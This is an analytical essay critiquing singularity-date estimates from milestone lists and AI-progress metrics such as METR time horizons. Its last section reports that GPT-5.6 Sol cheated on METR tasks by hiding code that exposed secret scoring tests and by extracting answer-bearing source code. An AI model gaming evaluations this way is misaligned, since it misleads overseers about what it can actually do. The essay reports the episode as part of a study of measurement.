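The estimated date also depends on where the list starts. In the slides *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, Korotayev reports that Panov's formula gives 2064 when applied only to human history, beginning in the Middle Palaeolithic.

| List | What the analyst fitted | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis, 2002 | Complexity against milestone number (Modis, exponential) | 2020, or 2025 if counted from 2000 |
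| Modis, without the Big Bang | Rate against years left (Korotayev) | 2029 |
| The same, with AI added in 2023 | Rate against years left | about 2051 |
| Panov, complete | Date against event number (Panov) | 2004 |
| Panov, human history only | Date against event number | 2064 |
| Panov, complete | Rate against years left (Korotayev) | 2027 |

Korotayev traces the first attempt to estimate a singularity date to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 already calculated two different dates, 1921 in one version and 2025 in another.

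### How independent the lists are

Korotayev says he began to take milestone lists seriously only when two independent ones, by Modis and Panov, gave nearly the same equation. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other, and they had no source in common. Of the 30 works that Panov consulted, 18 were by Russian scientists writing in Russian, while Modis relied on publications in English. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them correspond.

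This is good evidence that the two men did not copy from each other. But the lists differ most in the deep past, which barely affects the singularity date. From the invention of agriculture onwards they are much alike:

| Event | Modis | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 11,000 years ago | 12,000–9,000 years ago |
| Writing and the first states | about 2900 BCE | 4000–3000 BCE |
| Buddha, the Greeks | about 440 BCE | 800–500 BCE |
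| Fall of Rome, rise of Islam | 560 | 400–630 |
| Printing and the Renaissance | 1461 | 1450–1550 |
| Steam and industry | 1775 | 1830–1840 |
| Modern physics, cars, aircraft | 1900 | none |
| Nuclear energy and the transistor (Modis); information revolution (Panov) | 1950 | 1950 |
| Internet (Modis); end of the Communist bloc, information globalization (Panov) | 1995 | 1991 |

The lists differ mainly in the date they give for industrialization and in whether modern physics has its own entry. Two people who learned roughly the same outline of world history at school could produce these columns without using any of the same sources. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2020), Korotayev observes that after 40,000 BCE both lists correspond closely to major technological breakthroughs. He concludes that they measure technological growth, but the pattern also means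 that the compilers shared an idea of what counts as a milestone. Kurzweil's chart is not a third independent source, because it uses Modis's dates.

The two-year difference between 2027 and 2029 also means little, because one of the dates has a standard error of 17 years. Korotayev concedes in a note that their closeness is largely a coincidence and that he would not take it too seriously.

His stronger argument does not depend on the exact year. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin showing that world population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between successive milestones in human history, while the intervals between them shrank by about the same factor. Milestones would then arrive at a rate proportional to population, as one would expect if more people produce more inventions. However, any two hyperbolas that end near the same date have this property. If the time left shrinks by a factor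 of 2.7, both the population and the milestone rate must grow by that factor. Fomin's result therefore restates the similarity of the two curves, and the milestone curve still depends on the choice of events.

### The same events on a logistic curve

Modis's preferred reading of his list is that acceleration has ended. He fitted the complexity of his milestones with a bell-shaped curve, the rate of growth of a logistic curve:

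ΔC = M·r / [(1 + e^(−r(x − x₀))) · (1 + e^(r(x − x₀)))]

Here M is the ceiling of the logistic curve, r sets its steepness and x₀ is the position of the peak. The variable x is the number of the milestone, from 1 for the Big Bang to 28 for the Internet, not time.

Modis plotted milestones by their number in the sequence because recent ones are so close together that no logistic curve in years could fit them. On this axis, consecutive milestones are one unit apart, whether the true interval is 5 billion years or 50. But a milestone's horizontal position now depends on how many earlier events the analyst has listed, and a curve that is symmetric in milestone numbers is very asymmetric in years. The 2002 fit puts the next milestones 38, 45, 69, 124 and 245 years apart, and the intervals keep growing roughly as earlier ones shrank. From this symmetry Modis inferred that the Universe will end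 in about 15 billion years, which treats a milestone's number in the list as a measure of time.

The peak came at milestone 27.89, which he translates as 1990. When he applied the method to a list of 13 events by the researcher Richard Coren, he got a peak around 1860. He calls this agreement exceptionally good but grants that it must be fortuitous. The 130-year gap is small on a scale of 15 billion years, but large for anyone who wants to know whether change is still accelerating.

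The data did not clearly favor either the logistic curve or the exponential. Modis measured each fit by chi-square, which divides each miss by its estimated error, squares the results and adds them up. A good fit gives a value near the number of data points minus the number of fitted constants. The logistic fit scored 20.2 against an expected 24, and the exponential 28.3 against an expected 25, so either curve is acceptable. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024, first published in 2022), Modis says that the two describe the data comparably well except at the most recent point, which the exponential overestimates. That point is the 1950 cluster, and its value depends on the 45 years between 1950 and 1995. The previous interval, from modern physics to the 1950 cluster, was 50 years, so the evidence for a slowdown comes mainly from one interval that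 was only slightly shorter than the one before it.

The logistic and exponential fits did make different forecasts. The logistic puts the next milestone 38 years after the Internet. In 2002 Modis counted from 2000 and got 2038. He later counted from 1995, his listed date for the Internet, and got 2033. The exponential, also counted from 1995, implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. His update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* points out that none of the three appeared and treats this as confirmation that no singularity is coming. By the 2022 article, five milestones were due under the exponential, and he again counted none. He wrote that there had been many small ones, but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

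Modis deserves credit for publishing dates, because a forecast that could fail is worth more than a good fit to old data. But Modis also decided whether the predicted milestones had occurred. The exponential forecast would look more accurate if smartphones or social media were counted as milestones.

### AI as the fourteenth milestone

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as the milestone he had expected in 2033. It came 28 years after the Internet milestone, whereas the logistic fit had predicted a gap of 38 years and the exponential fit 13.4. The logistic prediction was ten years too late and the exponential nearly fifteen years too early, which slightly favours the logistic.

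AI also came sooner than the 2002 curve allows, 28 years after the previous milestone. The bell peaks at M·r/4, or 0.0266 with the constants Modis published, so the shortest interval between milestones on that curve is 38 years. The 28-year interval could still be scatter around the curve, but Modis refitted the curve, and its shortest interval is now 26 or 27 years. The peak also moved, from milestone 27.89 on a list of 28 in 2002 to milestone 13.75 on a list of 14 in 2025. Both times it fell just before the latest event on the list.

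Modis's new list covers only humans, beginning with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago. He reused Sagan's and Boyer's lists and one that he had drawn up with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. He added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited, and a few suggestions from other scientists after emailing more than 100 Nobel laureates. He then merged the resulting 128 events into 14 canonical milestones. The fourteenth, AI, has no complexity value until another milestone follows it, so he fitted only the first 13, which gave 2052 for the milestone after AI. He expects that milestone to combine advances in fields such as bioengineering and nanotechnology, which he had earlier expected to share the 2033 milestone with AI.

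To check whether the forecast was robust, he repeated the fit with only the 56 "major" events, those that appear at least twice in the pooled data. The forecast became 2050, and he kept that date in 2026. A difference of two years looks reassuring, but the two sets of data are hardly separate. The major events are among the 128, and as Modis says, they weigh heavily in the averages that date the larger clusters. He also says that the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, dominate the fit. Those six define five intervals:

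| Interval | All 128 events (years) | 56 major events (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance to industrial revolution | 311 | 287 |
| Industrial revolution to modern physics | 127 | 103 |
| Modern physics to nuclear energy and DNA | 55 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy and DNA to Internet | 44 | 46 |
| Internet to AI | 28 | 28 |

The check shows that events mentioned only once have little effect on the forecast. It can't show how the forecast would change if Modis had chosen or dated the latest milestones differently, because the last interval is the same in both columns and the one before it is nearly the same.

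He could have made those choices differently. He dates a milestone to the time when society began to feel its impact significantly, and a reader might date AI well before 2023 on that basis. If AI is dated to 2013, the last interval shrinks from 28 years to 18, and the complexity of the Internet rises from 0.036 to 0.056, about two and a half times the value for nuclear energy and DNA. A series still growing by that factor shows no sign of a peak.

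How analysts combine developments into milestones matters as much as how they date them. The fourteenth milestone combines AI with big data and social media. If social media had its own entry in 2008, the last 28 years would split into intervals of 13 and 15 years, the first of which is close to the 13.4 years that the exponential implied. A stricter analyst might instead decide that AI is not yet as important as the Internet. The list would then end in 1995, and the last two intervals in the column for major events would both be 46 years, showing no acceleration since 1900.

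Modis considers it an advantage that the fit depends on recent centuries, because people are unlikely to have forgotten a milestone of the highest importance from such a short period. He also argues that dropping several of the earlier milestones would hardly change the result. Both points are fair, but the curve still has three adjustable constants and depends mainly on five intervals. A more demanding check would be to vary the dates and groupings of the events after 1900 and report how much the forecast changes.

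## Whether memory alone can produce acceleration

People usually remember more events from the past ten years than from any decade of their grandparents' lives. If the compilers of milestone series share this bias, their lists will become denser towards the present even if major events have always come at a steady pace. An analyst who fits a curve to such a list will find acceleration and get a singularity date.

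### Equal space for longer and longer stretches

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber drew up his own list of milestones and then proposed an exact version of this idea. His list assumes an endpoint in 2040 and counts backwards in 80-year lifetimes. Modern humans begin to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, the bow and arrow appear at 256, agriculture at 128 and writing at 64. The halving continues down to the personal computer and the Web, half a lifetime before 2040. He allows each date an error of about 10 percent.

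Schmidhuber in effect chose a series of time intervals first and then found events to fit them. The interval at eight lifetimes before the endpoint, centred on 1400, includes the Mongol empire, the Chinese voyages of exploration, guns, the Renaissance and the Reformation, but most other periods would also have supplied enough events to fill an interval. The 10 percent error allowance also makes the endpoint imprecise. Moving it from 2040 to 2006, the year of the article, shifts every interval by 34 years, which is less than 10 percent of the distance to the endpoint for the seven oldest of his twelve entries.

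Schmidhuber warns readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence, so he may have noticed the patterns that suit him and ignored the others. He adds that the historians whose lists Kurzweil used were all contemporaries and probably had a similar bias. He then imagines a historian in 1525 applying the same reasoning. Printing reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, the remaining ones add up to another 24 years, and history converges around 1540.

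His explanation is that if the past is divided into periods, each longer than the one after it by a constant factor, they all take up the same amount of space in memory. For example, the period between four and eight lifetimes ago takes up about as much space as the period between two and four. He suggests that this may hold for both one person's memory and a society's history books, and that it may explain why there have always been prophets announcing that the end is near.

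Modis raised the same doubt in 2012, asking whether there might be no acceleration at all and the crowding of milestones might be "simply a matter of perception". Someone had told him to add Facebook to his list because it was as important as the Internet. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook or the Internet was. He argued that fewer events stand out the farther back a society looks, and that this alone could explain the exponential pattern of his milestones. If so, the apparent singularity would not be tied to 2045 or any other particular year.

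In 2025 he still saw some truth in this, but he thought that a handful of the most important milestones would still be considered important in the future, especially those from the short period since the Renaissance. He also thought that the importance of recent milestones had already been recognized, since people saw the importance of the Internet and AI at once, and that of nuclear energy before it arrived.

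This reply deals with forgetting, but a list can also become too dense at the recent end because its compiler sets a lower bar for recent events. Recognising events instantly doesn't prevent this. Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 would also have instantly recognised the great events of his time, including many that hardly anyone now remembers. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, Schmidhuber remarks that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance.

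### A list with no acceleration behind it

A null model is a simulated or derived case with no real acceleration, which shows whether a method reports acceleration anyway. Schmidhuber's rule supplies one for milestone lists. Let T be the date when the compiler makes the list and s = T − t the age of an event at that time. Equal space for each doubling of age means that the listed events lie evenly along the logarithm of s. The number of them between ages s₁ and s₂ is therefore

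c · ln(s₂/s₁)

where c is a constant. A short span of ds years at age s contains c · ds/s events, so the rate per year is

c/s = c/(T − t)

This is a hyperbola with k = 1. It becomes infinite at T, the singularity date, which is when the compiler made the list.

Suppose someone lists past events in 2000 and remembers one from 5 years earlier, one from 10 years earlier, one from 20 years earlier and so on, doubling each time. Twenty events reach back 2.6 million years. An analyst then calculates the rate at each event in the usual way, as 1 divided by the number of years to the next event. The table shows some of these rates.

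| Age in 2000 (years) | Date | Years to next event | Events per year | Rate × age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,621,440 | 2.6 million years ago | 1,310,720 | 0.00000076 | 2 |
| 10,240 | 8241 BCE | 5,120 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 1,280 | 720 | 640 | 0.0016 | 2 |
| 320 | 1680 | 160 | 0.0063 | 2 |
| 80 | 1920 | 40 | 0.025 | 2 |
| 20 | 1980 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1990 | 5 | 0.2 | 2 |

The rates in the invented list fit y = 2/x perfectly, where x is the number of years left until 2000. Korotayev fitted Modis's real list with y = 2.054/x^1.003, where x is the number of years left until 2029. The invented list therefore closely matches the real curve's exponent and constant, although the constant depends only on how many events the compiler includes. The dates don't match, since the invented list's curve becomes infinite in 2000 and Korotayev's in 2029.

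Seven of the twenty invented events fall after 1460, and the intervals between them shrink as they do between the earlier events. The rule therefore produces acceleration within the last five centuries as well as over the last million years, so Modis can't exclude a memory effect by pointing to the short period since the Renaissance.

A small change makes the null model more realistic. Compilers may hesitate to include very recent events because they can't yet tell which will last. If they treat each event as though it were d years older, the rate becomes c/(T + d − t) and the singularity moves to T + d. If d is 25, a list made in 2000 would put the singularity in 2025, even though memory alone produced that date.

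### Does the date move when the list is remade?

If memory produces the curve, a new list made a century later should give a singularity date a century later. It should also have fewer events from the period just before the first list was made. In the example, the compiler of 2000 lists five events from the twentieth century. A compiler who follows the same rule in 2100 lists only one of them, from 1940, and replaces the others with events from the twenty-first century. If the acceleration is real, the later compiler should keep all five and get the same singularity date as before.

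The existing lists hardly allow this test, because nearly all of them date from the past 25 years:

| List | Made | Singularity date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, fitted by Korotayev | 2002 | 2029 | 27 |
| Panov, fitted by Panov | about 2004 | 2004 | 0 |
| Panov, fitted by Korotayev | about 2004 | 2027 | 23 |
| Schmidhuber (date assumed, not fitted) | 2006 | 2040 | 34 |
| Modis, new list, exponent fixed at 1 | 2025 | 2040 | 15 |
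| Modis, new list, exponent free | 2025 | 2058 | 33 |

Panov's result matches the simple null model, since the singularity date he estimated is about the year he published it. The other estimates fall 15 to 34 years after publication, which agrees with a memory effect plus some hesitation, but also with a real singularity near the middle of this century. Henry Adams made his calculation in 1909, early enough to separate the two explanations, but he gave both 1921 and 2025, so his work doesn't settle the question.

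Agreement among modern researchers also can't show whether memory alone can produce the acceleration. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, stresses that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently placed a turning point around the middle of the 21st century. Their independence makes copying unlikely, but if memory works the same way in all three countries, researchers who make their lists at about the same time will get about the same date.

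Modis's two lists come closest to a proper test, because one person made both, 23 years apart. The last two rows of the table come from fitting a hyperbola to the 14 dates in his 2025 appendix, by least squares on the logarithms of the rates. The singularity date moved from 2029 to 11 years later with the exponent fixed, and to 29 years later with it free. It should move by 23 years under the null model, and not at all if the singularity is real. However, the older date has a standard error of about 17 years and the newer one, with the exponent free, of about 13, so the movement could be chance. The second list also reuses data from the first, so it had little opportunity to become sparser in the middle.

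Even a clear shift in the estimated dates would have more than one possible explanation. Singularity dates estimated from population also moved later as newer figures came in, but that was because population growth slowed, which had nothing to do with memory.

The most recent interval counts somewhat against the simple null model. For a list made in 2002, the model predicts that the next milestone after 1950 should come about 25 years later. In Modis's list, the next milestone is the Internet, 45 years later. That interval is 1.8 times the predicted length, whereas his intervals typically differ from the fitted curve by about 20 percent. But this is only one interval, and if he had listed the personal computer separately in the mid-1970s, most of the discrepancy would have disappeared.

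A convincing test would need old lists, such as the tables of great events in early universal histories. If compilers in 1750 and 1850 also listed milestones more and more densely towards their own time, and later compilers dropped most of the entries that had been recent then, memory would be a better explanation than real acceleration.

### The evidence from population and technology

Korotayev (2020) discusses this objection as the Weber–Fechner law in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference people can feel between two weights is a roughly constant fraction of the weight, and Gustav Fechner inferred that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Applied to the past, the law would mean that two events seem distinct only if the interval between them is at least a certain fraction of their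 age. The shortest noticeable interval would then be proportional to s, which leads to the same hyperbola as Schmidhuber's rule.

Korotayev grants that perception can produce a hyperbolic series but concludes that the pattern in Panov's and Modis's lists comes mainly from a real hyperbolic acceleration. In *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of the volume containing Korotayev's chapter, Harper (2020) agrees and considers the pattern clearly shown to be real.

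Korotayev presents the supporting evidence in a Russian article on how planetary complexity is related to population, *О взаимосвязи между формулой увеличения планетарной сложности и уравнением гиперболического роста численности* (2020). He compares Panov's milestone rates with Kremer's estimates of world population and finds a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line. A separate series of technological growth rates, by Leonid Grinin and colleagues, has a correlation of 0.992 with population. The strength of the relation surprised Korotayev, who explains it by Kremer's argument that more people produce more inventions.

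Population estimates come from censuses, tax records and archaeology, so they depend little on anyone's judgment of what was important. They are therefore evidence, independent of the lists, that something in human history accelerated. It is harder to tell whether their correlation with the lists shows that the lists measure the same acceleration.

For the invented list's nine events from 8241 BCE to 1960, the rates that follow from memory alone have a correlation of 0.99 with the populations that the 1960 formula of von Foerster and colleagues gives for the same dates. A list without any information about history correlates with population almost as well as Panov's does, because any two quantities that stay low for millennia and rise steeply in the last two centuries will have a correlation close to 1.

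The algebra in Korotayev's article leads to the same difficulty. If population grows hyperbolically and multiplies by a constant factor α between milestones, then the number of milestones up to date t is

n = A − C · ln(t* − t), where C = 1/ln α

and A is another constant. The null model gives the same equation with T in place of t*. The two explanations differ only in the date at which the curve becomes infinite, and the lists leave that date uncertain by decades.

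Grinin's series is also a list of milestones, so it adds less evidence than it seems to. According to Korotayev, Grinin and his colleagues identified the main transitions in technology and calculated growth rates from the time between them. They also included some secondary transitions, which gives them almost twice as many as Panov since the invention of agriculture. As a result, the factor between their successive intervals is close to the square root of Panov's. Doubling the number of entries in any list evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale would give that result, whether the spacing came from memory or from history. An outside standard for choosing the transitions would help, but Grinin regrets in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* that few well-grounded studies describe technological development systematically.

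Memory and real acceleration could both be at work, but then the curve should be steeper. If major events really did become more frequent in proportion to 1/(t* − t), and an event's chance of making the list also fell with age in proportion to 1/(T − t), the rate on the list would be the product of the two. For events much older than the gap between T and t*, that product falls with age with an exponent of about 2, whereas the fitted exponent is 1.003. So if the acceleration is as strong as Korotayev believes, the compilers must have corrected for forgetting almost completely. If forgetting instead shaped the list as strongly as assumed here, major events must have come at a nearly constant rate. In Schmidhuber's version, every doubling of age gets the same number of entries however many events took place, so this choice doesn't arise, but the list then contains no information about the true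 rate.

Korotayev's explanation fits the latest milestones better than the simple null model does. Kremer's reasoning implies that about the same number of person-years should pass between one milestone and the next. By Modis's newer dates, the world lived through roughly 110 billion person-years between modern physics and nuclear energy, 170 billion between nuclear energy and the Internet, and 190 billion between the Internet and AI. These totals differ by less than a factor of two, although population grew about fivefold over the whole period. For a list made in 2025, the null model implies a gap of about 15 years after the Internet, but Modis's dates give 28. The comparison rests on three intervals between dates that one man chose, so it is only a reason to take the population explanation seriously.

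Korotayev doesn't expect the hyperbola to continue. He writes that the end of hyperbolic population growth in the early 1970s should radically change the pattern of technological growth too. On his account, the evidence that makes the past acceleration more credible also makes an actual singularity in 2027 or 2029 less likely.

### Dividing by elapsed time

Evolutionary biologists face a similar puzzle, because evolution seems to go faster over short periods and towards the present in fossils, genomes and extinction records. Some researchers have looked for new theory to explain this. O'Meara and Beaulieu, in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales* (2024), argue that measurement errors produce most of the pattern.

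A rate of evolution is an amount of change divided by the time t it took. The measured change is the true change plus a measurement error h, which does not depend on how far apart in time the animals lived. The error therefore adds h/t to the calculated rate. For example, if two populations have the same true body size but their measurements differ by one unit, the apparent rate is 1 unit per year if they lived a year apart and 0.01 units per year if they lived a century apart. Plotted against t, these rates lie on a hyperbola even though body size did not change.

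O'Meara and Beaulieu fitted the formula

rate = h/t + m·t + b

to five sets of data. Here b is a constant rate, m·t a rate that changes steadily with time, and h/t the hyperbola expected from noise. Two of the sets contained changes in body size, and the others contained mutation rates in mitochondrial DNA, rates at which new species form and rates of extinction. As a control, they simulated 25,000 evolutionary trees with a constant rate of branching and no measurement error. The best fit had a positive h in all five real sets, and the hyperbola accounted for most of the rate over short times. The control gave a flat line.

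They then shuffled the amounts of change at random among the time spans and recalculated the rates. This removed any real relation between change and time, since a summer's change in water fleas might now be paired with the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. In the largest set, with 5,886 observations of body size, the formula explained 86.9 percent of the variation when fitted to the real data. When they fitted it to shuffled data and applied it to the real data, it still explained 85.6 percent on average. The shuffled version did substantially worse for the mitochondrial data, though still fairly well. The control also became hyperbolic after shuffling.

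The result shows that a plot of this kind would look almost the same whether or not rates of evolution were constant, so it doesn't show that they are constant. In simulations with a lot of noise, the method sometimes reported a trend when the true rate was constant. O'Meara and Beaulieu did not study errors in the time spans.

Like the rates in these data, a milestone rate is a fraction with elapsed time in the denominator, but its numerator is always 1. Shuffling the numerators among the intervals would leave every rate unchanged, so the rates contain no information except the dates. The horizontal axis isn't independent of the rates either, because the time left until the singularity at each milestone includes the interval to the next one. A long interval therefore produces both a low rate and a large distance from the singularity. No point can fall below the curve 1/x, because the next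 interval can't be longer than all the time that remains. Part of the fit that Korotayev reports, with an R² of 0.9989, follows from this overlap.

The parallel doesn't extend to the order of the intervals. Events separated by 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1 years accelerate, but events separated by the same intervals in the order 2, 16, 1, 8, 4 do not, and dividing 1 by each interval can't restore the trend. Noise in the dates can't easily create the trend either, because the intervals in Modis's first list shrink from billions of years to decades. Errors also tend to be larger in ancient dates than in recent ones, whereas the biological argument assumes errors of the same size at every age. The shared denominator can therefore make a milestone curve look smoother than it should, but the intervals must shrink for another reason, such as memory, the compiler's way of grouping events or a real acceleration.

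O'Meara and Beaulieu recommend that biologists measure change over equal spans of time, as researchers do with tree rings. They mention a study of bird extinctions that used 100-year windows and, contrary to expectation, did not find the highest rate in the present. Fitting a curve to the level of population or output also avoids the problem, because the analyst uses the value at each date without dividing by the time since the previous date. Analysts working with milestones could similarly count events per century, but on Modis's 2025 list, almost every century before the Renaissance would have a count of zero.

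## Which measure of AI progress is fitted

Researchers test AI models as they come out and publish dated scores, so an analyst who fits a curve to those scores doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory of which events mattered. But someone still has to choose what to test and how to score it, and these choices can make the same few years of progress look like a straight line, an exponential or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

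### Five series and one date

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted hyperbolas to five series about AI and put a countdown with millisecond precision on the result. Pedersen calls the exercise unhinged, but explains the method clearly and is open about its weaknesses. The series were:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that a dollar buys
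- the intervals between major AI releases
- the number of papers about "emergent" AI behaviour on the preprint server arXiv in the previous 12 months
- the share of code written by Copilot, an AI programming assistant

The formula was

y = b/(t₀ − t) + c

where t₀ is the singularity date. Each series had its own b and c, but all five shared t₀.

Pedersen found that minimising the total squared error over all five series always gives the latest date the search allows, because a hyperbola with a distant singularity is almost a straight line. If a five-year record ends 8 years before the singularity, the slope of the hyperbola grows by a factor of 2.6 over those five years. If it ends 1,000 years before, the slope grows by 1 percent. A series that rises steadily or levels off is therefore best fitted by the hyperbola closest to a straight line, which is the one with the latest date. An analyst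 who stopped the search at 2100 would have reported 2100.

Pedersen therefore looked at each series separately and accepted a date only if the fit was better there than at both earlier and later dates. Only the count of papers passed, giving a date on a Tuesday in 2034. The curve has two constants to fit to the Copilot series' two data points, so it fits perfectly whatever t₀ is. Leaving out the papers moves the date back to the edge of the search range, and leaving out any other series changes nothing. A reader later found that three of the MMLU scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them and got the same date, to the millisecond. The MMLU scores had no influence on the date, so the fact that it didn't change is not evidence that the estimate is reliable.

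Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The fits don't support the claim about machines, because the choice of units largely determined which series could point to a singularity. An MMLU score and a share of code can't exceed 100 percent, so neither series could follow a hyperbola for long. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line in that series means exponential growth in what a dollar buys. The count of papers isn't capped at 100 percent, and Pedersen fitted it without taking its logarithm.

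### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a measure without a built-in ceiling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent.

METR starts with a suite of tasks, 228 in the January 2026 version. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no usable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

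Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures. If t is the length of a task, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h and β come out of the fit. When t equals h, the fraction is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The other constant, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's figures imply an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. That is a shallow curve. It gives 98 percent success on one-minute tasks, 80 percent at an hour and ten minutes, 50 percent at 12 hours and still 40 percent at 24 hours.

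The time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though many readers have taken it to be how long an AI model can work by itself. An AI model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. METR's January 2026 note on limitations, by one of the original paper's main authors, corrects this misreading and adds that people often overstate how precise the measurements are. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50 percent horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing each one. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

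METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the release date and fits a straight line, which amounts to fitting an exponential. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### Doubling times from two task suites

In January 2026 METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with the present one. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. METR's announcement of the new suite gives doubling times for three fitting windows:

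| AI models released | Doubling time, old suite (days) | Doubling time, new suite (days) | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17-fold |

METR gives a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days for its estimate of 130.8 days. The other two results in that column fall outside this interval because it is calculated for a fixed window. The choice of window matters to readers who want a single number for the speed of progress. The headline growth rate in *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a commentary on the update, lies between the rates for the two later windows. Its author expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

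The first row hardly changes between suites, partly because METR didn't run the oldest AI models again. The row's trend line since 2019 combines old-suite values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new-suite values for later models. In the other rows, the new suite makes progress look faster, although METR estimated both trends from mostly the same AI models. The horizon of the earlier of two GPT-4 versions fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and that of the later one from 8.5 to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. As a result, the horizon doubles 6.5 times between the earlier GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the new suite, compared with 5.7 times on the old one.

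METR attributes most of these changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and a smaller part to new testing software. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better, which is plausible because the suite has twice as many tasks of eight hours or more. But METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others.

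### Twelve hours or five

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalized large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. When an AI model passes most of the suite, there are few failures to fix where its curve crosses 50 percent, so a shallower curve crosses at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less.

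METR's note of March 2026 on modelling assumptions describes the correction and then tries other reasonable analyses. They affect Claude Opus 4.6 most, because it was the AI model nearest the end of the suite:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 (hours) |
|---|---|
| METR's usual method, after the correction | 12.0 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 |
| Same β for all AI models | about 8.4 |
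| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5.3 |

In the second row, the AI model's score falls by a quarter even though it is credited with extra successes. The usual curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the best-fitting curve shallower, which moves the 50 percent point to longer tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and moves the point back to shorter tasks.

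The fall to 7.2 hours comes mostly from a handful of public AI research tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation. METR treats the difference as a reminder of how much a few tasks can matter.

METR correctly points out that reasonable choices mostly leave the result inside its confidence interval, which often extends a factor of two in each direction. However, nearly all the alternatives METR tried lowered the recent horizons, whereas such an interval suggests that the real value could as easily be higher as lower. In METR's tests, the curve with one β for all AI models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and it gives 8.4 hours instead of 12.

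A lower value for the newest AI model also changes the trend, unless the older values fall by the same factor. An increase from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 12 hours is 7.7 doublings, while an increase to 5.3 hours is 6.5. Over the same period, the lower value would make the doubling time 18 percent longer.

### Cheating and the shortage of long tasks

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any public AI model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when an AI model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests used for scoring. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives three results from the same runs:

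| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counted as successes | over 270 | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. Even at the shortest January doubling time, that many doublings would take more than a year.

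Counting cheating as failure measures what the AI model completes as instructed, but may understate what it could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to satisfy the scoring program by any means. Leaving the attempts out would be neutral only if GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks. In practice, it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that determine the horizon, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

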